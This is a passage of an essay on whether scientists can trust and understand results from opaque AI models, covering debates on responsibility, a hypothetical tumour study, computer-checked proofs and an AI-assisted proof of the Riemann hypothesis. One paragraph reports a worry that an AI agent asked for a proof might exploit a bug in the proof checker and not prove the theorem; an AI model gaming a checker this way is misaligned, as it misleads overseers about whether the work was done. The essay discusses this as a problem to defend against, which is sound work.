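2. They are justified in doing so only if they have good reasons to trust someone who can take responsibility for the work.
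3. Nobody can hold an instrument responsible. Scientists could still use instruments they didn't understand, because somebody they trusted understood the instrument and could answer for it.
4. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque model, not even its developers, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for how it works.
5. Scientists who use such a model to justify a claim therefore depend on something that no trustworthy person can answer for, and the chain of trust breaks.

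The third step describes how people trust a bridge's engineers and builders when they cross it. By this standard, the tumour laboratory's commercial cleaning program is less of a problem than its network. The program's code is secret, but presumably somebody at the company knows what it does, and the laboratory can ask whether it has reason to trust that person. The laboratory built the network and can inspect every weight, yet nobody vouches for it in the same way.

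Koskinen uses a patch of jumbled colours, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, to illustrate how little people know about what such models respond to. When somebody placed a printed copy in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else it showed. Engineers can guard against the patch now that they know about it, but it is not entirely clear why it works so well.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account of scientific knowledge that accommodates both the need for trust and the way scientists now work. She thinks computational reliabilism doesn't provide one because it doesn't address who is responsible. She doesn't conclude that scientists should give up opaque models, and she agrees with Duede that opacity is harmless when researchers use a model only to find a hypothesis, which they then justify without it.

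### Could the scientist and the model be one agent?

If a scientist and a model together formed a single agent, the scientist could perhaps take responsibility for both. Koskinen examines three accounts of how people and instruments combine, and finds that none of them solves the problem of responsibility.

Ronald Giere argued that the Hubble Space Telescope, other instruments, computers and many people make up one system that produces knowledge, but that only the people are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. His account works as long as somebody is responsible for understanding each piece of equipment and keeping it functioning correctly. Nobody can fully do that for an opaque classifier. The classifier becomes what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent, something scientists depend on as they would on a colleague but cannot hold responsible.

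Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard hold that an instrument can become part of an agent if the person using it is in a position to react when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might easily miss a subtler mistake. In the tumour laboratory, the pathologist can notice obvious mistakes in the four familiar groups, but she has no expectations about the fifth, so a tumour wrongly placed there would not look wrong to her.

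Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor. He argues that people don't supervise their own memories, so an instrument that has become part of someone's mind shouldn't need supervision either. Koskinen replies that Clark also expects people to take care while they are learning to use a new tool, and neither the scientist nor the developer can fully do this with an opaque model. For a tool to count as part of someone's mind, Clark also requires that the person accept its output more or less automatically, which scientists who test opaque models clearly don't do. Oddly, this means that the more carefully the tumour laboratory's members check the network, the less it counts as part of their minds.

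Koskinen's better objection is that science doesn't accept what human minds produce without checking it. Historians, for example, know how memory fails, so they question a recollection before accepting it as evidence. However scientists arrive at an idea, they have to support it with reasons that others can examine. An opaque model's output may have no such support except an approximate explanation produced afterwards.

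### Peters and the three-year-old

Peters agrees that science requires trust between people, but thinks Koskinen asks too much of anyone who takes responsibility for a tool. Koskinen assumes that they must fully understand everything inside the tool that affects its output. Peters thinks it is enough that they can design, monitor and control the tool so that it works reliably and by accepted procedures. Developers can do this even if their model is opaque to them.

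Peters offers the parent of a three-year-old as a counterexample to Koskinen's condition. The child's brain is more complex than any existing AI, and the parent may have no idea why the child acts as he does, but the parent is commonly liable if the child damages something. Peters infers that people can take moral responsibility for something whose workings they don't fully understand.

Legal liability is weak evidence for the kind of responsibility at issue here. A duty to pay compensation doesn't require a parent to explain anything, and an insurance company could take it over. Under German law, parents generally don't have to pay if they supervised the child properly. That rule comes closer to answerability, because a parent can give reasons for having left the child alone with a hammer. But those reasons explain only the parent's conduct, and the parent may be unable to say why the child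 swung the hammer. A parent's promise to pay for any mistakes in a three-year-old's report also wouldn't lead anyone to accept the report as scientific evidence.

The tumour laboratory's computer scientist is in much the same position as the careful parent. The computer scientist can explain why the network condenses 18,000 measurements into 32 numbers, which tumours it was trained on and how the team tested it. Peters is right that these are real answers and that people can give them without understanding the weights. But a referee can't learn from them why one patient's tumour is in the fifth group.

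Peters also fears that Koskinen's argument will excuse developers. If nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque model, a company could sell a badly tested one and blame its complexity. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters quotes Koskinen's May 2024 reply that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for making tools for which they cannot take *informed epistemic* responsibility. On this view, they must answer for releasing the tool even though they cannot vouch for its individual outputs.

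Peters replies that developers have epistemic responsibility too, because they shape what a model learns. They can measure how much each input affects the classifications, change or remove some of the inputs, retrain the model and measure again. They will still be uncertain about what the model uses, but scientists are uncertain about every conclusion they draw from incomplete evidence. He therefore suggests treating responsibility and trust as matters of degree. This seems right, because a developer who has looked for signs of late freezing in the network's classifications can answer more questions than one who hasn't. Somebody then has to decide how much is enough, and a laboratory that wants to change patients' treatment should have to answer more questions than one that wants to interest biologists.

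### Opaque minds and opaque models

Peters's other objection is that researchers can't observe all the processes behind their own judgements. Koskinen herself says that they are never fully aware of their background assumptions. If responsibility required a full understanding of the processes behind a judgement, no researcher could take responsibility for her own conclusions, which is absurd. The reasons researchers give may also be rationalisations they came up with after making up their minds.

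In her reply, Koskinen denied that the two cases are alike. In the passages Peters quotes, she requires that someone be able to describe the basis of a classification on request and explain the criteria for individual cases. Scientists can publish everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. She thinks explanation methods don't provide this, so researchers cannot check whether a model's choices are acceptable.

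Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She justifies it by pointing to plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans and her excellent record. An opaque classifier could likewise come with a map of the image regions that affected its output, details of its training and its measured accuracy. Peters argues that if the neuroradiologist's reasons are good enough, the same kinds of reasons can be good enough for the classifier's output.

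The parity holds in some cases. When the neuroradiologist points to plaques, a colleague can check the scan for them. Doctors already regard plaques as evidence of the disease, so it hardly matters whether they actually prompted her judgement. If the classifier's map highlights the same plaques, the colleague can check them the same way. In the tumour laboratory, however, the explanation for putting a tumour in the fifth group might be a list of 900 genes that nobody has shown to mark a distinct kind of tumour. The pathologist would know what the network had used but still have no reason to accept the grouping.

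People also differ from models in that colleagues can hold them to their explanations. If the neuroradiologist says she diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from plaques in a certain region but ignores similar plaques in the next patient, colleagues can ask her why, and she can change her practice or give a further reason. Peters accepts that people can bring their future behaviour into line with their explanations in this way, whereas a model's developers have to do it for the model. He thinks they can do so by monitoring and constraining the model. But they first have to know that the explanation was faithful. Peters recommends comparing several explanation methods. Agreement between them would be encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues found little of it in their DNA-binding study.

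So Peters has shown that Koskinen can't require full knowledge of the process that produced a conclusion. But his objection doesn't refute her requirement that the reasons be public, which a laboratory can fail to meet even with a perfectly faithful explanation.

### Trusting the people who test the model

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) rejects the idea that anybody needs to understand an opaque system, using AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Ortmann thinks it is enough that researchers have shown convincing empirical evidence that the system is reliable in a given context, and that trustworthy people did the evaluation.

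This keeps a role for trust but changes the third step of Koskinen's argument. The person who vouches for the instrument can now be someone who has tested it but doesn't understand it. Evaluators can lie, cut corners or hide failed tests, so scientists can trust them in Baier's sense. Others can also ask them how they know that the system works. This reply to Koskinen is convincing for protein structures, where experiments eventually show the right answer.

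It is less convincing for cases unlike those the evaluators have tested. Suppose they try the tumour network on n patients who have already had chemotherapy for an earlier cancer. All of these patients have one of the four familiar subtypes, and the network classifies every one correctly. The highest error rate e that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

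e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the network makes no errors on 300 patients who have had earlier chemotherapy, its true error rate for such patients could still be up to about 1%. With 20 patients, it could be as high as 14%. If the evaluators have tested no such patients, the results put no limit on the error rate. The evaluators could still argue that earlier chemotherapy makes no difference. But they would need to know something about how it affects the genes and how the network responds to them, so they would no longer be vouching for the network based on tests alone.

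Readers can easily overlook such limits. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't suit. Lee is writing about AI tools that evaluate research, but doctors could make the same mistake with a network's validation if they read "validated on 600 patients" and assume that the result applies to their own patients.

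Even a properly conducted evaluation may not give a doctor knowledge of a particular case. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that when a doctor relies on an opaque system in a high-stakes situation, the doctor's belief could easily be false, despite good evidence that the system is reliable. Ortmann could reply that the same is true of any test with the same error rate, including a blood test that everyone understands. But a doctor who understands the blood test may recognise a patient for whom it doesn't work, while a doctor using the opaque system depends on the evaluators having thought of that kind of patient.

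For the fifth group, the evaluators can't count the network's mistakes because they have no independent diagnosis to compare its results with. They can establish and vouch for the findings that the group reappears when the laboratory retrains the network and that its members relapse more often. But until somebody finds another way to recognise a real subtype, they can't vouch that the network detects one reliably.

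### Treating the model as an expert

Patients usually can't follow their doctors' reasoning, but they are right to rely on it. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) models the use of opaque AI on this relationship. Ross thinks laypeople's trust in experts rests mainly on the institutions that certify them, and much less on their moral goodness. Boards examine doctors, license them and can take the licence away. If similar institutions could certify opaque models, people might be justified in deferring to the models too.

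Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. She argues that people should use an opaque model in matters that seriously affect others' welfare only if neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the required scale, transparent models can't practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. She notes that many systems already in use wouldn't meet these conditions. For instance, a transparent process may be able to review job applications as well as opaque programs do.

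The comparison fails where certification depends on time. Societies learned over many generations which credentials to trust, and nobody has a comparable history with AI. As a speculative substitute, Ross suggests counting a network's training epochs, or complete passes through its training data. But epochs are a poor measure of experience. A thousand passes through the same 2,400 tumours add no new cases, whereas a pathologist with twenty years in the job has seen thousands of new patients and found out what happened to them.

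Her other suggestion is more useful. Laypeople are reassured when many independent experts agree, so developers could train several models with different designs on different data and see whether they reach the same answer. Ross admits that enough sufficiently varied models may not exist, and they would have to be more independent than today's large language models. A doctor has a reason to be careful because she would lose her living if she lost her licence, but the threat of revoking a model's certificate can only influence the company that supplies it, so scientists would be back to trusting people.

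### Is there a responsibility gap in science?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because the maker or operator controls it and can predict its behaviour. If a machine changes its behaviour as it operates, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve blame for the harm it causes, and the machine can't be blamed either. The tracking and tracing conditions that Ratti adapted for science began as an answer to this kind of worry about autonomous weapons.

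Blame is usually easier to settle in a laboratory. Suppose the four researchers publish their fifth subtype, and another team then proves that late freezing produced it. If the hospitals' storage logs were available and nobody checked them, the researchers are at fault, even though the network is opaque. If the hospitals had lost the logs, perhaps nobody is at fault, but the researchers still have to correct or withdraw the paper. Scientists are used to this, because they also make honest mistakes with instruments they fully understand. The network's weights are also fixed, so the laboratory can test before publication the same network it will use afterwards. A researcher who uses a company's model online is closer to the situation that worried Matthias, because the company may change the model without telling her.

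Rules can also settle in advance who must answer for a result. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2026), a draft from Finland's national research integrity board, TENK, makes researchers and research organisations responsible for research integrity when they use AI. In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) want scientists to say that they trust only people and organisations, and that they rely on models, so that it is clear who is responsible.

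Bruynseels and colleagues also describe the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust, which helps to show how much responsibility the laboratory's members can take. For Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. A passenger can trust a pilot in this sense without believing that the pilot feels any goodwill towards her. The laboratory's members can commit themselves to checking the logs, reporting failed tests and withdrawing the paper if the result doesn't hold up. They can't sensibly promise that the network has used only features of the disease, because they have no way to make sure of it.

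If other teams fail to find the fifth group and nobody can work out why, the researchers can withdraw their paper and accept full blame, but they can't say what went wrong. Another laboratory that has trained a similar network on a different cancer then doesn't know whether its own result has the same problem. Assigning responsibility more firmly would not help that laboratory, because it needs an explanation.

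### What the tumour laboratory would have to do

By Koskinen's standard, somebody must be able to explain what the five groups are based on and why a given tumour belongs to its group. Nobody in the laboratory can do this for the fifth group. The laboratory could still treat that group as a suggestion and look for a mutation that its tumours share. If it found one that defined the group well, the oncologist could answer the referee without mentioning the 32 numbers.

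Peters would let the computer scientist answer for the network if the pathologist and the oncologist helped design it and AI experts verified and validated it. The team would also have to keep monitoring its performance and give explanations of its outputs that are understandable, plausible and faithful enough for the purpose. To test whether an explanation is faithful, the computer scientist could alter the genes it ranks highest and see whether the network assigns the tumour to a different group.

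Under Ross's conditions, the laboratory would first have to go back to the readable points system, at least for any test that affects how doctors treat patients. It could consider the network only if the points system performed worse, and preferably after other teams had trained differently designed networks on other patients and found the same group. Somebody would also have to judge whether the benefits to patients outweighed the harm from wrong classifications.

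Ortmann's standard requires evaluators whom other scientists have reason to trust, and tests on the kinds of patients the claim is about. Its difference from Koskinen's standard would matter most if the search for a shared mutation failed. The fifth group would then remain a hypothesis under Koskinen's standard. Ortmann's would let the laboratory report as a finding that patients whom the network places in the group relapse more often after standard chemotherapy, once the evaluators had confirmed the relapse rates at other hospitals. The laboratory could report this even if nobody could yet say whether those patients share a disease.

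## What is missing when a result is verified but no one understands it?

If evaluators at ten more hospitals confirmed that patients in the tumour laboratory's fifth group relapse more often after standard chemotherapy, the laboratory would know something useful about these patients. But it still couldn't say why they relapse, so it wouldn't know whether they need a higher dose or a different drug, or whether the group will still predict relapse when hospitals change the standard treatment.

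### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) takes the distinction between knowledge and understanding from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. People can know something because someone told them, but to understand it they have to grasp it for themselves. The oncologist knows the relapse rates because the statistician reported them. Suppose a biologist then reports that tumours in the fifth group make a protein that pumps the drug out of their cells. The oncologist could repeat that sentence without understanding the relapses. Somebody who understood them could work out that a higher dose might overwhelm the pump, and that a drug the pump can't remove might work at the ordinary dose.

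Working out such consequences is a skill, and the philosopher Henk de Regt ties scientific understanding to scientists' skills. If he is right, a database can store scientists' findings but not their understanding of them.

The distinction affects what counts as progress. Alexander Bird, whose account of scientific knowledge Zakharova applied to AlphaFold, thinks science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so every new correct result counts. Finnur Dellsén thinks it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and regard a correct result that nobody can explain as only potential progress. On Dellsén's account, the tumour laboratory might claim to understand relapses a little better because it can predict them better than before, but it makes those predictions by running the network, not by grasping how a relapse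 comes about.

### Understanding as an aim of science

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but gives no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but nobody could explain why a vaccine from the oracle worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. They assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument still holds as models improve.

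Their principle is that science must aim, among other things, at "durable, collective human understanding", and that this understanding should serve people's ends and values. A community can understand something collectively even if no member grasps all of it, as long as its members grasp all of it between them. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, for instance, fills well over 10,000 journal pages. About a hundred mathematicians wrote it, and each part had at least one author who understood it. Such understanding is durable only if each generation teaches it to the next. The facts don't determine which parts of the world are worth understanding, so people have to decide that based on what they value.

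Understanding has three dimensions in this account:

- *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limitations. The tumour laboratory can do this for its relapse statistics but not for the grouping they depend on.
- *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge a claim and, if necessary, reject it. The pathologist has this ability when she knows that earlier chemotherapy altered the genes behind a result.
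- *Capability retention* is the ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on one AI system. Hospitals would lose it if they left all subtyping to the network and stopped teaching pathologists to recognise the four familiar subtypes on slides.

Heidari and Mohseni think people can often still comprehend what an AI system has found, and that heavy reliance on AI is more likely to erode critical assessment and capability.

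They offer three rationales for the principle. The intrinsic rationale is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The instrumental rationale is that people who understand their methods can anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of AI. An AI system that has been accurate so far may go wrong in a new domain or pursue aims that people don't share, so people need a check that doesn't rely entirely on the system itself. The third rationale, collective self-determination, is that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

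*After science* (2025), by James Evans and Eamon Duede, raises a related concern. Heidari and Mohseni cite it for the observation that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. For example, farmers might spread an AI-designed bacterium that doubles the wheat harvest, although nobody knows how. They would have more control over their harvests than ever, but if the yield collapsed in the fifth year, nobody could tell them why or what to change.

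In this framework, a *verified finding* is a claim that people have checked by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It becomes an *understood finding* when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. If AI produces verified findings faster than people can absorb them, the share that anyone understands will fall. Heidari and Mohseni want papers to label AI-found results as verified or understood.

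### The four-colour theorem

In most sciences, not understanding a result also leaves some doubt about whether it is true. Biologists would like an explanation of the fifth group partly because it would be further evidence that the group is a real subtype. In mathematics, a proof can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a statement is true even when nobody knows why, so it is easier to see what is missing.

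The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with the help of a computer. They assumed some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. The computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that any map containing it could be replaced by a smaller one that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

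No person could check by hand all the cases in Appel and Haken's computer-assisted argument for the four color theorem. Mathematicians debated whether the two had proved the theorem or only shown that it was true, a question the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko examined in 1979. If a proof must be an argument that a mathematician can follow from beginning to end, this was not a proof, because readers had to rely on a computer for most of the checking.

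Heidari and Mohseni think that mathematicians came to accept the computer-assisted proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. The proof is opaque because of its size, like the simulations at the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who studied it could say why the computer was checking those cases and what would follow if they all succeeded, but the strategy doesn't explain why they all succeeded.

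In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston held that the point of proof is human understanding and not the certification of theorems. A proof can fall short of that aim even when no computer is involved. A mathematician can check that every line of a colleague's argument follows from the ones before without seeing what idea makes the argument work.

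### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can now have a computer check a whole proof, provided somebody writes it in a sufficiently precise language. The most popular program for this is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started. Lean treats a statement as a description of what would prove it, and a proof as a piece of data that fits the description. A proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", one therefore writes a function that swaps the two parts of a pair:

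(a, b) ↦ (b, a)

Lean's kernel, the small program that the rest of Lean depends on, checks that the function returns what the statement requires. If the author had forgotten to swap a and b, the kernel would reject the proof. A proof of a difficult theorem combines an enormous number of such pieces, built from definitions and a few axioms. The kernel checks them in the same mechanical way, without anyone needing to understand the idea of the proof.

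Lean's kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's users had long guarded against this by running proofs through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same mistake. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being told to, but built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

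Even a perfect proof checker can only certify the formal statement it receives, which may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if 3 and 5 are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless author could use this subtraction in a definition and produce a valid proof of a different theorem. People who understand the mathematics have to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

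Writing a proof in Lean can also help people understand it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate and clarify a complicated new proof. A person had found the argument, and others had to work through it to write it in Lean. When an AI system writes the Lean code, nobody has to work through the proof.

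### OpenAI's release of October 2026

AI systems now produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* put the number of papers at 722. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Many of the results came with Lean proofs.

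Neal McBurnett, who followed the release closely, downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent. He adds in *After the heroes* (2026) that this didn't involve understanding any of them. One person could thus confirm the formal proofs in a collection that a community of mathematicians would need a long time to absorb.

OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to share its results, and published them with procedures for revising and citing the papers. It also promised better citations and explanations in future releases. These steps help, because people can learn from a proof that comes with a readable account of its ideas. But Heidari and Mohseni point out that AI-generated proofs, unlike the proof of the four-colour theorem, may come with no strategy that any person understands.

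### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any s greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, except at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is ½. If so, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x · ln x / (8π) for any x of at least 2,657. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million. The estimate is about 130 too high, which is within the limit of about 550.

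On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, likely more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. One of the independent checkers checked it in less than 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) recorded on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

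The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The certification answered four questions without requiring anyone to understand the argument.

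| Question | How people answered it | What they had to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it | The hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof | How to run Lean |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | How to compare formal statements |
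| Is every step valid? | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof | Lean's logic |

Mathematicians can use the result straight away. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and these now hold without that assumption. But Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first wrote that a paper would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real length was about 60,000. He also guessed that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

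People understand parts of the proof. Within a day, a reading project had published *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into 14 components and identifies one hard estimate. The estimate limits how far a running total over the primes can rise above its expected value across certain long stretches of numbers. A zero of the zeta function with a real part above ½ would affect the total in a way that this limit rules out. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is ½, so none has a real part below ½ either.

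Mathematicians understand well the kind of steps that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. The hard part is proving the estimate, which takes long chains of constructions from the theory of automorphic forms, a highly technical part of number theory. The project could name these constructions and link each step to the code, but that does not yet explain why they produce such a strong limit. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying a few days after the announcement, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

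The proof also involved some human strategy. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge recalls steering the search from a simpler setting towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that he says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. This places the proof somewhere between the four-colour theorem and a proof that no person planned. It also shows that the labels "verified" and "understood" are too coarse if they suggest that people understand either all of a result or none of it. A mathematician today could defend the final steps of this proof but could defend the estimate only by pointing to the checkers.

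### Is a formal proof enough?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should rethink what they want from a proof. For most of history, proofs were intelligible and shareable, so mathematicians could grasp the ideas and discuss them with one another. In principle, anyone with the right training could check a proof without relying on somebody else's word. Such proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. Philosophers usually say these proofs still justify their conclusions because somebody could, in principle, turn each one into a formal proof. That explanation makes the formal version look like the ideal and the intelligible version like an approximation of it, even though only the intelligible version gives people the ideas.

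They are right about what is missing, but it would be misleading to conclude that Alpöge and Claude have not proved the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who compiles the code and runs several checkers has better grounds for believing the result and relies less on other people's word than most readers of a long conventional proof, who have checked only a little of it themselves. A readable manuscript does not replace these checks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, is working on a separate 940-page attempt, which Masullo says is far from ready.

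In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao proposes that mathematicians give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. Digesting includes explaining proofs, refereeing them and finding the "right proof" to replace a result's first one. If most of the 60,000 pages are unnecessary, much of this work remains to be done.

Lean also weakens one of Heidari and Mohseni's rationales, at least in mathematics. They argue that people must understand AI's results to have an independent check on AI. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had such a check without understanding the proof, though they did have to understand the statement and the checkers. This rationale is stronger in cancer research, where no program can certify that a fifth subtype exists. In mathematics, the case for understanding depends more on its intrinsic value and on what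 people can do with the ideas, such as adapting them to other problems.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians set out what they wanted from AI several months before these results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany and colleagues, grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University and appeared on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration describes proof as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. It warns that automation could permanently destroy broader understanding of the field.

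The declaration asks individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, credit the earlier work behind a result and keep full responsibility for its correctness, without giving credit or responsibility to an automated system. It asks mathematical organisations to hold automated results to standards that might include a human description of the central arguments and, where appropriate, formal verification. It also asks them to insist on peer-reviewed publication, which press releases and blog posts can't replace, and to support research laboratories that are independent of industry. It calls on governments to regulate the AI industry and invest in public computing. It asks companies that work with mathematicians to follow the same standards and let employees speak openly about company policies.

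Alpöge's release met some of these requests better than others. Anyone can run the checks on his code, which fits the declaration's demand that people be able to verify an argument independently, but he published no human description of the central arguments. The declaration has no way to enforce its requests, and it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

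### Lives lost by waiting

The most serious objection to putting understanding first is that if AI could find a cure years sooner by working alone, patients would die while researchers tried to keep up. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without that understanding.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their principle governs what scientists record as understood, not what doctors may use. Once a drug has passed clinical trials, patients can have it while researchers investigate why it works. In an emergency, researchers may even skip trying to understand a result, provided that the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide this democratically, the decision is public, and researchers give priority to understanding the result later.

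This answers the objection for anaesthesia and lithium. But the two examples also show that people can often manage what they don't fully understand. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones, and doctors avoid harm by measuring the amount in a patient's blood, which they can do without knowing how the drug steadies mood. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people also lose some of their autonomy when they use what nobody understands. This seems exaggerated for a single drug that a patient can stop taking, but it is more plausible for a society that bases its farming, medicine and energy supply on findings that nobody can explain.

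Part of the objection remains. If the tumour laboratory can afford either to evaluate its 50-gene test at more hospitals or to find out why the fifth group relapses, but not both, choosing to seek the explanation may delay a benefit to patients. Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies don't remove this tradeoff. They give reasons for accepting it but don't show how much understanding is worth, which will differ between a theorem about primes and a treatment for cancer.

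### Dependence as normal

Scientists have always relied on things that other people understand, as Hardwig observed, so dependence on AI might be nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a biologist depends on a statistician, somebody in the community still understands the statistics and can answer questions about them. If nobody understands an AI system's output, the community as a whole lacks that understanding, and nobody in it can answer such questions.

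Ortmann would answer that scientists need only good evidence that the system is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this may be enough for knowledge, but not for understanding. The Riemann hypothesis example supports both sides, because the checkers provide about as much evidence of correctness as anyone could ask for, but mathematicians still want to know why the theorem is true. Ortmann's objection therefore justifies believing AI's results, but it doesn't show that nothing is missing.

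### AI systems as members of the community

Heidari and Mohseni argue that people need understanding because science serves human ends. They don't rule out that AI systems could become members of the scientific community, but say this still wouldn't give people any understanding. If systems that can generate, explain and criticise claims did belong, what they understand might count towards the community's collective understanding. Today's systems also can't answer for their claims as scientists do, since they have no reputation to lose and nobody can sanction them as colleagues.

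This reply depends heavily on self-determination. If understanding is valuable in itself, it isn't obvious why it should be valuable only in people. Heidari and Mohseni also admit that if researchers could verify that an AI system was reliable and shared their aims, they would have less need to understand its work to catch its failures. But the objection doesn't affect the argument that a society must understand what it decides about, so it weakens two of their three rationales without defeating the principle. An AI system that taught people what it had found would also serve the principle, whether or not anyone called it a member.

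A related objection is that a perfect AI would know which research people value and could choose the questions for them. Heidari and Mohseni compare choosing research questions to holding an election. Even if a program could predict the winner with certainty, the result would get its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison is convincing for major research priorities. They agree that people can delegate smaller choices if they keep the power to set standards and reject proposals.

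### Understanding that science has always lost

Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could calculate by hand what their statistical software does. If science survived these losses, it might survive the next ones. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when individuals stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole process, including the criticism people would use to find its errors.

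The word "usually" matters because scientists have sometimes lost understanding without passing it to anyone, as happened with the heavily patched climate models. But the builders of those models still judge the results against what they know about the climate. If AI took over that judgement too, the loss would be greater than any earlier one, so this objection is weaker than the one about lives.

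The objection does help to separate a lack of understanding from a loss of it. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians gained a theorem they can't yet explain, but they lost no understanding, and nothing prevents them from studying it for the next twenty years. They would lose something if people stopped learning enough mathematics to study it, or stopped wanting to. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan fears that AI will cause this, leaving fewer and fewer people who can follow the best results or even want to.

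## Do researchers keep their critical judgement in practice?

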